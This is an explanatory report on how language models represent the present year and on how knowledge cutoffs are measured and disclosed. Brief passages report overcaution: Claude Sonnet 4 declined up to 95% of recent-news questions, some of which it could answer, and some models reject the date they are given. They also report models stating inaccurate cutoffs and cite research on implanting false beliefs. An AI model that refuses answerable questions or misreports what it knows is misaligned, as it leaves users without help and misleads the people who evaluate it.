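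A finer version of the measure adds a month to the prompt. Its mean error is 0.75 years, but more than half of the total error comes from OLMo2 7B, which switches in January 2029, five years after its cutoff. Without that model, the mean error would be under five months. The paper does not explain the outlier, but the prompt's odd word order, which puts the year before the month, may have contributed.

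The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo2 models, which can help show where the associative current year comes from. Pre-training had two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on a smaller, higher-quality selection. Van Adrichem and colleagues built two simple models from samples of each stage's data. The n-gram model counts how often each verb directly follows the exact words "In [year] there". The co-occurrence model counts how often each verb appears anywhere in the same sentence as "in [year]".

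| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| N-gram counts | 2020 | 2024 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 2017 | 2023 |

All four shift to a later year when the data changes. The language models' tense probabilities also match the counts better than they match a baseline that ignores the year. Within each stage, the associative current year stays fairly stable, and fine-tuning hardly affects it.

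### How a year leads to a tense

Inside OLMo2 7B, the link between a year and a tense looks much like the link between a person and a fact about them. The researchers looked for the link between year and tense using distributed alignment search, which works on pairs of prompts. One example pair is "In 1960, there", which the model continues in the past tense, and "In 2050, there", which it continues in the future tense.

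They run the model on both prompts and record the activations at the last token of the year, at the same layer. They then pick a direction in the space of activations, represented by a vector u of length 1. The position of an activation h along that direction is a single number, u·h. They replace this number in the 1960 run with the number from the 2050 run and leave everything else alone:

h′ = h₁₉₆₀ + (u·h₂₀₅₀ − u·h₁₉₆₀)u

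The swap succeeds if the model then continues the sentence with "will" instead of "was". The search adjusts u to make swaps succeed as often as possible on 20,480 training pairs, with years from 1000 to 4000. The researchers then test u on 1,024 other pairs.

They found a direction that controlled the tense in every layer from 4 to 22. A random direction succeeded 14% of the time, the share of pairs where both years already took the same tense. The same search in an untrained network succeeded 0% of the time. Swapping in the activation from a phrase with no year, such as "In summary there", mostly failed, but it worked in up to 46% of cases at some layers.

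Some swaps used activations from numbers that aren't dates, such as 1953 in the arithmetic problem "16 * 1850 + 1953 is". These swaps controlled the tense almost perfectly in the early layers, but by layer 20 they worked only 35% of the time. So the direction seems to represent the size of a four-digit number at first and to become specific to dates in later layers. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that early layers mostly encode a year's numerical size.

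The direction u may encode much less than a full date. A swap counts as a success if the tense changes, so swaps could succeed even if u encoded only "past" or "not past".

Researchers also disagree about how far to trust this kind of search. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how the search can find a direction that combines two components, one that varies with the year but doesn't affect the output and one that affects the output but is normally inactive. The swap then forces the inactive component to take unusual values, which changes the output by a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered that defining an illusion this way would rule out even explanations that people find intuitive, and that the critics' examples result from how they trained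 and tested their directions. Jing Huang and Christopher Potts worked on both the reply and the current-year study.

The comparisons with a random direction and an untrained network don't rule out the problem. A separate experiment addresses it better because it removes computation instead of inserting unusual values. The researchers set the output of attention or feed-forward layers to zero, five layers and one token at a time. The tense changed most when they did this in early layers at the year and in late layers at the final token. The location of the mechanism therefore seems fairly well established, more so than the exact direction.

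### How a model learns to name a year

The declarative current year appears at a different point in training. The table gives the average for each OLMo2 model, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts.

| Stage | OLMo2 1B | OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, stage 1 | 2015 ± 2.3 | 2016 ± 3.7 |
| Pre-training, stage 2 | 2011 ± 15.0 | 2016 ± 3.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2023 ± 0.0 | 2023 ± 0.0 |

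The base models' answers match neither the cutoff nor the most common year in their data (2008 for the first stage and 2010 for the second). The models give the year they answer with a probability of only 4% to 6%. After fine-tuning, they answer every prompt with 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data, and give it a probability above 50%.

Fine-tuning could have this effect because it teaches the model to answer questions, or because the examples mention 2023 so often. To separate these explanations, the researchers fine-tuned the 1B base model again on altered data. In one run, they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data and no years. The resulting model consistently named 2021, with a probability of 19%. A control model, fine-tuned on the unaltered data, named 2023 with a probability of 47.5%.

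Eight other runs used all the examples, but with a constant between −35 and +200 added to every four-digit number. Seven of the models named exactly the shifted year, and the eighth was one year out. So the examples largely determine which year a fine-tuned model names.

The paper concludes that models acquire declarative knowledge of the current year only in post-training. The run without years suggests a slightly different account, because that model had seen no years since pre-training and still came within two years of the cutoff. Pre-training had presumably given it a fair estimate of the date, which it could express only after it had learned to answer questions.

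To look for the mechanism, the researchers zeroed layers in OLMo2 7B while it answered four kinds of prompt: "What is the current year?", "Current year:", "What is the date today?" and "Date today:". They put two worked examples before each prompt and measured the change in the probability of the first part of the year, such as "202". The first token of the prompt often mattered most, even when it was unrelated to time, but this tells us little because models tend to attend heavily to the first token whatever it is. The other important tokens and layers varied with the kind of prompt, and the researchers found no pathway common to all four.

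This is weaker evidence of a difference from verb tense than it may appear. The important locations were fairly consistent within each kind of prompt and varied only between kinds, whereas the main causal tests of verb tense all used versions of a single sentence, "In [year] there". A fairer comparison would also trace the tense mechanism through several quite different sentences. The researchers also didn't report a search for a declarative direction like the one they ran for tense.

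### Attempts to change the year

If a model had a single internal estimate of the present, changing that estimate should change both the year the model gives and the tense it uses. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three ways of changing the estimate in OLMo2 1B.

The simplest method was a system prompt stating "The current year is" followed by a target year, tested with all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model named the target year in 50.7% of cases. Another version, fine-tuned with a system prompt that always gave the year as 2023, did so in 94.6%, so it had learned to read the year from the prompt even though it had seen only one year there during fine-tuning. The associative current year matched the target in 1.4% of cases for the first version and 1.7% for the second.

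The second method was the fine-tuning on shifted years described above. The third was weight editing, which directly changes a small part of the trained network. One edit, made with a technique called ROME, targeted the statement of the current year. Another, made with MEMIT, targeted the links between many years and their tenses.

The table gives the associative current year after each attempt to change it. The prompting column is for the version that had learned to read the year from the prompt.

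| Target year | Prompting | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Editing the year–tense links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

Prompting and fine-tuning moved the declarative year, the one the model names, to within a year of all eight targets. Editing the year–tense links left the declarative year at 2022 or 2023. The ROME edit did the reverse, changing the declarative year to the target every time while the tense still switched between 2020 and 2023.

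The 1.7% figure understates how useful prompting is. The associative current year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so every success must have been for a target in that range. Since 1.7% of 351 is about six, the prompt worked for six of those twelve years, though some of the matches may be luck. Those years matter most in practice, because a model with data up to 2023 will mostly be given dates between 2024 and 2030, and few people need it to treat 1912 as the present.

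A model can also switch tense in the right year but fit the target poorly in other years. The researchers measured fit as the average of −log(p) over all years from 1900 to 2250, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct tense if the target year is the present. A perfect model scores 0, and one that always gives the two tenses even odds scores 0.69. After the edit to the year–tense links, the model scored 0.10 or less for every target. The prompted model scored 0.91 for 2029, although its tense switched in the right year. The fine-tuned models for 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52, so they must have strongly favoured the wrong tense in many other years.

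Fine-tuning towards the near future moved the switch, but fine-tuning towards the past had no effect. Pre-training may explain the difference. The pre-training data contains a huge amount of past-tense text about 2005 and very little text of any kind about 2041, so fine-tuning has less to overcome when the shift is towards the future.

The researchers repeated the prompting experiment on larger models, including Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. The table shows the share of the 351 target years that each measure matched exactly.

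| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 100.0% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0% | 53.3% |

These results support the main conclusion that the two years can move separately, most clearly in Qwen3.5 4B and 9B. They don't support a general rule that the declarative year is easy to change and the associative year is nearly fixed. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B, the prompt moved the tense slightly more often than the named year. In Qwen3.5 27B, it moved the tense for more than half of the targets, most of them far from any date in the model's recent data. The results show no steady trend with model size, so extrapolating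 to the much larger models that most people use would be risky.

### Whether verb tense shows a belief about the present

The tense switch matches word counts, which is a reason to doubt that verb tense reflects a belief about the present year. A model that had learned only which verbs tend to follow which years would switch tense in the same way. The match doesn't settle the question by itself, because people also learn what year it is from evidence around them. The answer depends on whether the model applies the association beyond the kind of text it learned it from.

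The switch also appeared in six other sentence patterns with a much wider range of verbs. The researchers then tried twelve sentences that put the verb before the year, such as "The economy was strong in 2019", and compared the probabilities of the past and present versions. They report the same shift, although both versions became much less probable after the cutoff, probably because those years rarely appear in text. OLMo2 7B chose the expected tense even for years in the 3000s, which probably appear in few sentences of its training data.

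The association did not extend to events. The researchers replaced the year with something that happened in it, as in "During the Edward Snowden NSA surveillance revelations, there". A model that had learned the events' dates and had an estimate of the present should use the past tense for the 2013 event and the future tense for the 2028 one. The OLMo2 models favored the past tense for all 29 events, including those after their cutoff. The test has some flaws. The 2028 prompt mentions only "the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles", and the city also hosted the games in 1932 and 1984, so the past tense is reasonable. Sentences that begin with "During" are also usually about the past. Still, if the models had an estimate of the present that they could use generally, it should have had some visible effect.

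Questions about the latest instance of something gave no consistent year either. For 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics, the base models gave an older answer 81% of the time and the one current at the cutoff only 4% of the time. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar lag in Llama 2, whose data ran to September 2022 but whose answers to questions about changing facts fitted 2019 best. Fine-tuning the model on the answers for 2022, with no dates in the questions, improved its score for that year by up to 62%. The year that best fits a model's factual answers is therefore another candidate for its "present", and it can differ from both the year the model names and the year at which its tense switches.

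*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that not every internal representation is a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, but this standard is hard to apply to a base model's choice of tense, because the model's task is to continue a document that could date from any time. If the document dates from 2021, "In 2022 there will be" is the right continuation, even if the model's training data runs to 2023. On this view, a base model's associative current year is closer to an estimate of when a typical writer was writing than to a belief. The case for calling it a belief is stronger when a fine-tuned model is answering a user, because the relevant present is then the user's.

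The evidence so far suggests that small models learn a link between years and tenses that holds across many wordings and is located in a specific part of the network. The experiments don't show that the models use this link to reason about what has already happened.

### When the two years disagree

If a system prompt states that the year is 1988, OLMo2 1B names 1988 when asked for the year, but its verb tense switches at 2022. These two results leave open which year the model takes to be the present.

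Whether the model believes it is 1988 depends on what counts as a belief. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if it consistently gives that answer when directly asked. By that definition the model believes it is 1988, whatever verb tense it uses. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) sets further conditions, including sensitivity to new information and some logical consistency. The year the model states (the declarative year) is sensitive to new information, while the year its verb tense implies (the associative year) mostly isn't. But a model that names 1988 and then writes "In 2010 there was" is not consistent. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires a measure of belief to give the same result when researchers measure the same attitude in slightly different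 ways. Asking the year and checking the verb tense give different results here, but they may be too different to count as measuring the same attitude.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use a more practical standard in *Believe It or Not*, a study of implanting false facts in models. They judge the depth of a belief by whether the model uses it in related tasks, whether it survives challenge, and whether its internal representation resembles that of genuine knowledge. When they put false facts in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, the model used them in related tasks but often abandoned them under pressure. Stating the year in OLMo2 1B's prompt does worse, since it doesn't even change the model's grammar.

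However, resistance to challenge is a strange thing to want from a belief about the date. The date changes every day, and a model ought to give up its old estimate as soon as it gets good evidence of a new one. (Some models do the opposite and reject the date they are given.)

A similar difficulty affects the "belief rate" in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), which is the share of responses in which a model acts on a fact from its prompt without mentioning where the fact came from. For an ordinary Qwen3 8B model the rate was 0.09, because when it went along with a fact it nearly always named the prompt as the source. Training on documents about 10,000 other false facts raised the rate to 0.86 on simple questions. The method worked less well for events after the model's cutoff, which the model still attributed to the prompt. A correct date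 in a prompt is nearly always later than the cutoff, so models might attribute it to the prompt too. This wouldn't show that they disbelieve the date, since a person who has just looked at a calendar can also say how they know the date without doubting it.

It also matters whether the belief is attributed to the trained network or to the model in a particular conversation. A prompt doesn't alter the trained network, so there is no contradiction if the network generally expects the year to be about 2023 while the model in one conversation treats it as 2026. The two measures would still conflict if, within that conversation, the model named 2026 but wrote about 2025 as the future. "The model believes it is year X" is harmless shorthand when the measures agree, as they roughly do in a fine-tuned model with no date in its prompt. When they disagree, the phrase has no definite meaning until someone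 specifies which behaviour it refers to.

More capable models may answer more consistently. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether a patient had kidney disease and whether a player in a game was secretly the werewolf. They tested whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to questions they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. None of the cases concerned the date, but researchers could use the same approach to estimate a year from a large model's answers about the date, then check whether that year predicts its verb tense, its choice of office-holder and its arithmetic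 about how long ago something happened.

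## Where a model's knowledge ends and how that is measured

The year at which a model switches verb tense only roughly indicates where its training data ends. Researchers can get a finer estimate by testing what the model knows about each month. Knowledge of recent events declines over many months, often starting well before the stated cutoff, and at different times for different subjects. The three main ways of measuring this decline can give dates years apart for the same model, largely because each locates a different point in the decline.

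### Why the last months are thin

By the cutoff, people have had little time to write about the months just before it, and web crawlers, the programs that gather pages for training data, take time to reach new pages.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose people write 100 pages about each month's events during that month and 20 more in each later month. Collection stops on 30 June 2026. By then the crawlers have found a quarter of the pages written in June, half of those written in May, three-quarters of those written in April and all older pages. The last column counts the pages that mention a minor event, which appears in one in fifty pages about its month.

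| Month of the events | Pages collected | Pages on a minor event |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 25 | 0.5 |
| May 2026 | 55 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 90 | 1.8 |
| March 2026 | 130 | 2.6 |
| February 2026 | 150 | 3.0 |
| June 2025 | 310 | 6.2 |
| June 2024 | 550 | 11.0 |

The model's training data contains 8% as much text about June 2026 as about June 2025. If the model needed three pages to learn a fact, its knowledge of minor events would end in February. An event that took up half of a month's coverage would have more than 12 pages even in June, so the model's knowledge of major events would extend to the stated cutoff.

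*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries, comparing functions that stayed the same across all versions with functions that developers had added, removed or altered. For models whose stated cutoff fell within the period covered by these releases, scores on the changing functions dropped by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Scores on the unchanged functions stayed flat. Even GPT-5.5, whose cutoff of December 2025 is later than every release in the test, did worse on changing functions in newer versions.

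The researchers attribute the decline to how much code people had written for each version by the time of training, rather than to the cutoff itself. The larger drop after the cutoff suggests that the cutoff matters too, but the GPT-5.5 results are hard to explain without something like the researchers' account.

Training stages can also end at different dates, so a model could know a lot about events up to one date and much less about events between then and a later date.

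### Measuring perplexity on old and new versions of a page

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the distinction between a model's stated and effective cutoffs. Their method relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

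Comparing a model's perplexity on old and new versions of a sentence can date its knowledge. For example, a model might read a ten-token sentence that names a football club's manager and give each of the nine tokens other than the name a probability of 1/2. If it gives the previous manager's name 1/2 and the new manager's name 1/20, its perplexity is 2 on the old version and about 2.5 on the new one. The lower perplexity on the old version shows that the model learned that version better.

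Cheng and colleagues applied this to Wikipedia in four steps:

1. They took 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles and downloaded the version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest.
4. They rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1 and took the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff.

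Another test used 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. For models whose web data ended around early 2020, perplexity began to rise on articles from that time, so the effective and stated cutoffs for news agreed.

On Wikipedia articles, the version a model predicted best did not always match the date of the copy in its training data. Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, had their lowest perplexity on versions from March 2020. RedPajama 7B, a newer model, had a March 2023 copy in its training data, but its lowest perplexity was on versions from mid-2019. The date of lowest perplexity did not depend on model size in the two model families the researchers checked, and it stayed the same when they used as few as 100 articles.

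To find out why, they searched almost four trillion tokens of training data for copies of the articles and matched each copy to the month it most resembled. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. They identified two causes:

- Most of the newer models rely heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that comes out in successive releases. A release from 2023 contains many versions of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016.
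- Deduplication, the step that removes repeated text, misses many copies. The training data for Falcon contained two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers, even though its developers had tried to exclude Wikipedia altogether. RedPajama's data contained ten copies of the article on Adam Sandler.

Successful deduplication can also make a model's knowledge older. When developers removed the repeated Wikipedia copies from the Pile and retrained Pythia, the model's effective cutoff moved earlier because the March 2020 version no longer outweighed the older ones. A developer who wants a model to learn the newest version of a page may have to deliberately repeat that version in the training data.

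The month of lowest perplexity identifies the version that the model predicts best, but the model may also have learned from later versions. RedPajama 7B, for example, may well have learned some facts from 2023. The method also requires the probability of each token, which rules out most closed models.

### Asking about dated news

A more direct approach is to ask a model about events from different dates and find the date after which it stops answering correctly. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft 8,400 questions from them. They selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week, rejecting any that someone could have answered before the event. One example question is whom a gunman killed outside a New York City hotel on 4 December 2024.

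Each model had to answer concisely or write that it didn't know. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human judges.

To locate the drop, they put the scores in date order and ran an algorithm called PELT, which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011). PELT divides a series into segments at dates called changepoints. It chooses their number m and their positions to minimise

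C(segment 1) + … + C(segment m + 1) + βm

C measures how poorly a single level fits the scores in a segment, commonly as the sum of squared differences from the segment's average. Without the penalty β, the best solution would give almost every score its own segment. PELT finds the exact minimum quickly by ruling out dates that can't be the most recent changepoint.

The eight made-up scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 have an average of 1 and a total squared error of 6 when treated as one segment. Splitting them in the middle gives averages of 1.75 and 0.25 and reduces the error to 1.5, so the algorithm makes the split if β is below 4.5. Further splits to isolate the 1s reduce the error by at most 0.375 each. For any β between 0.375 and 4.5, the algorithm finds exactly one changepoint, and a lower β would produce more. Pęzik and colleagues don't report their value of β, which makes it hard to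 judge how reliable their smaller changepoints are.

The table gives results for nine of their 35 models.

| Model | Developer's date | Self-reported cutoff | Changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sep 2021 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2021, Apr 2022 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |
| gpt-oss 120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
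| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| DeepSeek R1 | None | Jul 2024 | Jul 2024 |

Models' self-reported cutoffs are a poor guide to where their knowledge ends. Of the 34 models with a measurable drop in scores, at least 20 gave a date earlier than their last changepoint and nine gave a later one. All four Llama models gave exactly the date Meta states, although their scores had dropped months earlier. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and OpenChat 3.5 gave September 2021, the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave both that date and 2023. These models may have picked up the September 2021 date from the many ChatGPT conversations posted online.

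Many models have more than one changepoint. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these partial cutoffs correspond to different stages of training, with a main body of data ending in early 2023 and a smaller amount of newer text.

A changepoint could plausibly mark the end of a training stage for any one model, but at least 13 of the 35 models, from nine different companies, have one in February 2023. It seems unlikely that so many companies ended a training stage in the same month. The questions may have become harder around then, or the companies may have relied on the same web data.

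Refusals are another complication, because a model may decline questions it could answer correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of questions from its earliest period, 47% from the middle one and 95% from the last. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of recall of world events, found that Sabiá-3 refused unusually often even for events before its stated cutoff. A changepoint can therefore show the date after which developers trained a model to stop answering, which may be earlier than the date its knowledge ends.

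### Auditing closed models

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) presents an audit for people who use a model to replay past decisions, such as whether to buy shares in September 2008. The replay is misleading if the model has learned what the market did next, so the audit includes a test of how late the model's knowledge extends. The audit needs only ordinary access to the model, and a full audit of a mid-priced model cost between $19 and $30.

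Jia gives the model only a date and asks for the market outcome that followed. He repeats this 20 times for each month, with settings that allow the answers to vary, and calculates a recall rate between 0 and 1. The effective cutoff is the last month with a rate above 0.1. A model that guesses confidently could keep a high rate past its real cutoff, so Jia also checks whether its answers before the measured cutoff are right more often than chance. Three small Llama models failed this check, which left 12 models with a measured cutoff.

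| Model | Measured cutoff | Stated cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2024 | Jan 2025 | 8 months early |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jun 2024 | Jan 2025 | 7 months early |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | Feb 2025 | 4 months early |
| GPT-5.5 | Jun 2025 | Dec 2025 | 6 months early |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Sep 2025 | Aug 2025 | 1 month late |
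| Claude Sonnet 5 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | 3 months early |

For the two Claude models, the stated cutoff here is Anthropic's reliable cutoff. Jia found no official cutoff date for the other five models, which came from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

The threshold of 0.1 is arbitrary, but for nine of the 12 models, using any threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 instead moves the estimated cutoff by at most a month. Kimi K2.6's cutoff moved most, by up to nine months. Changing how much the answers could vary moved another model's cutoff by four months. Differences of a month or two therefore mean little, but the differences of six to eight months for GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models are probably real, at least for US markets, the only subject the audit covers. A model could easily know about elections or sport from later months.

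### Why the methods disagree

Llama 3.1 is one of the few models that researchers have tested with all three methods, though they did not always test the same model size. Its stated cutoff is December 2023.

| Method | What the date marks | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | The version the model predicts best | May 2019 | Not tested |
| News questions | A sharp drop in average score | Mar 2023 | Feb and Sep 2023 |
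| Recall of market outcomes | The last month with some recall | No valid result | Dec 2023 |

The order of the dates makes sense if knowledge declines gradually. Perplexity is lowest where the training data has the most matching text, which can be years before that data ends. A changepoint comes where scores drop steeply, and a low threshold such as 0.1 detects the last traces of knowledge. None of these dates is the "true" cutoff. The steep drop matters most for judging whether a model's answers are likely to be current, and the last traces matter for making sure that it has never seen a test.

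The methods sometimes agree. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the last changepoint and Jia's measured cutoff are both June 2024, seven months before the date Google gives. Because one test used general news and the other used markets, their agreement is fairly good evidence that the model knows little about the second half of 2024. *NeoQA* (2025) reports a similar gap for GPT-4 Turbo, whose accuracy on weekly news quizzes dropped sharply around March 2023, although its stated cutoff was December 2023.

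### Knowledge from after the stated cutoff

Stated cutoffs are less often too early than too late, but the early ones matter more for testing, because researchers rely on the stated cutoff as the latest date a model could have information about. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the clearest case in the news test. Its scores dropped at its stated cutoff of September 2021 and again in April 2022, so it must have had some information about the months in between.

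The extra knowledge could have come from post-training. A developer may publish the date its pre-training data ends and then fine-tune the model on examples that people wrote a year later. Text generated by a newer model could also add newer facts to the training data.

Tests can credit a model with knowledge it doesn't have. Jia warns that several providers now turn on search or other tools by default, which makes a test of memory meaningless unless the researcher turns them off. Lucky guesses also raise scores. GPT-4 Turbo stayed above the 25% expected by chance on four-option quizzes about news it had never seen, probably because it could rule out some options by common sense. Scoring can also be too lenient. When Pęzik and colleagues asked for the date of George Foreman's death, which was in March 2025, a model could reply that he was still alive and get a high score, because the scoring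 model rated this answer as reasonable.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all publish cutoffs for at least some models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) lists stated cutoffs of June 2026 for xAI's Grok 4.7 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Pęzik and colleagues found no published cutoff for the models they tested from Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a test of financial knowledge, lists none for DeepSeek-V3.2. Cipollone and colleagues also found none for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, so they left it out of their cutoff analysis.

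When a developer gives no cutoff date, people often turn to unofficial websites, and Jia found that these contradict one another. Even *LLMLagBench* lists July 2025 as the developer's date for Moonshot's Kimi K2, but that date comes from a third-party site, and the model's measured knowledge ends in January 2025.

The meaning of a published cutoff date can also change. In July 2025, Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge was most reliable up to March 2025. Its later documentation, *The next generation of Claude Models*, gives January 2025 as the reliable cutoff and March as the end of the training data. The January date fits the December 2024 changepoint better.

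Anthropic's pages also differ in which date they give. One help article gives the later of Haiku 4.5's two dates but the earlier of Sonnet 4.6's, August 2025. A model table from April 2026 puts the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data in January 2026. Anthropic's October 2026 overview refers readers to its Transparency Hub for both cutoffs, but the hub's summaries of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 include a release date and no cutoff.

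Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format and includes a field for the latest month in which the provider collected training data. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that trains the model further on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

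This field could be very useful for designing tests, since it should give the latest possible cutoff date even when a company doesn't publish one. It is less useful for judging what a model knows, because a page collected in May 2025 may have been written in 2016, and the field doesn't show how much of the data is recent.

DeepSeek's summary shows that the collection date needs care even as an upper limit. Gao and colleagues report that, according to the summary for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, some of the data was collected no later than about May 2025. Jia's audit found recall of market outcomes up to July 2025. The two-month gap is close to the audit's margin of error, so the summary may be right. But that date covers only some of the data, and the rest could be newer.

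The difference didn't affect their study, because all the papers in it appeared after August 2025. But their margin for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was smaller than it looks. Alibaba gives no cutoff for that model, so they used the date Jia measured, December 2024. Measured dates tend to come before the end of the training data, by as much as eight months in Jia's results. A gap of that size would put the end of the model's training data in August 2025, just before the earliest papers in the test.

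## What a model says it knows compared with what it knows

If a developer publishes no cutoff, or publishes one that doesn't match the effective cutoff, the obvious alternative is to ask the model. But people can mean three different abilities when they speak of a model knowing where its knowledge ends:

- **Reciting a cutoff** means giving a date when someone asks for one.
- **Judging a fact** means deciding whether the model knows the answer to one particular question.
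- **Acting on the judgement** means hedging, declining to answer or searching when the answer is doubtful.

A model can state its knowledge cutoff correctly and still misjudge which facts it knows. Llama 3.3 70B recites a cutoff of December 2023, the date Meta publishes, yet it often claims to know economic figures from months for which its answers are close to guesses.

### Where the recited date comes from

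A model can't simply look up its cutoff in its training data. The developer decides when to stop collecting text, and nothing in the documents collected by then shows that they are the last. Documents that mention a cutoff usually describe an earlier model. A model could estimate the date from the latest events it remembers, but the final months have so little coverage that the estimate would probably be too early. Training also puts little pressure on the model to get the date right. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how models describe their own behaviour, points out that "nothing in training selects for accurate self-models".

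Developers therefore supply the cutoff date. Fine-tuning a model on examples that state the date would probably work, since van Adrichem and colleagues made a small model name almost any year by shifting the years in its fine-tuning data. The other way is to put the date in the system prompt, as OpenAI does for its two gpt-oss models. OpenAI warns that these models won't work correctly without its prompt format. In the news test by Pęzik and colleagues, both models still gave September 2021 as their cutoff, although OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card lists June 2024. Either the test prompts lacked the date or the models didn't use it.

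Anthropic has used the system prompt this way since at least July 2024. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024) states that the model's knowledge was last updated in August 2023 and asks the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would. The Fable 5.1 prompt keeps the comparison to a well-informed person, but Anthropic now asks the model to mention the cutoff only when it is relevant. Anthropic also warns the model that earlier messages in a conversation may correctly give a different cutoff, because users can switch models partway through.

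In the Claude apps, asking for the cutoff therefore mostly tests whether the model can read its prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, these prompt updates don't apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. If a company uses the API and doesn't supply a date, the model's answer comes from its training.

### How FinDendro compares claims with answers

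A date in the prompt helps less with individual facts, because a model may know one figure from a given month and not another. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues built a test called FinDendro to compare what models claim to know with what they get right. Their main concern was backtesting, in which researchers ask a model to forecast past events and compare the forecasts with what happened. If the outcome was in the training data, the model may draw on it instead of predicting, a problem called hindsight leakage.

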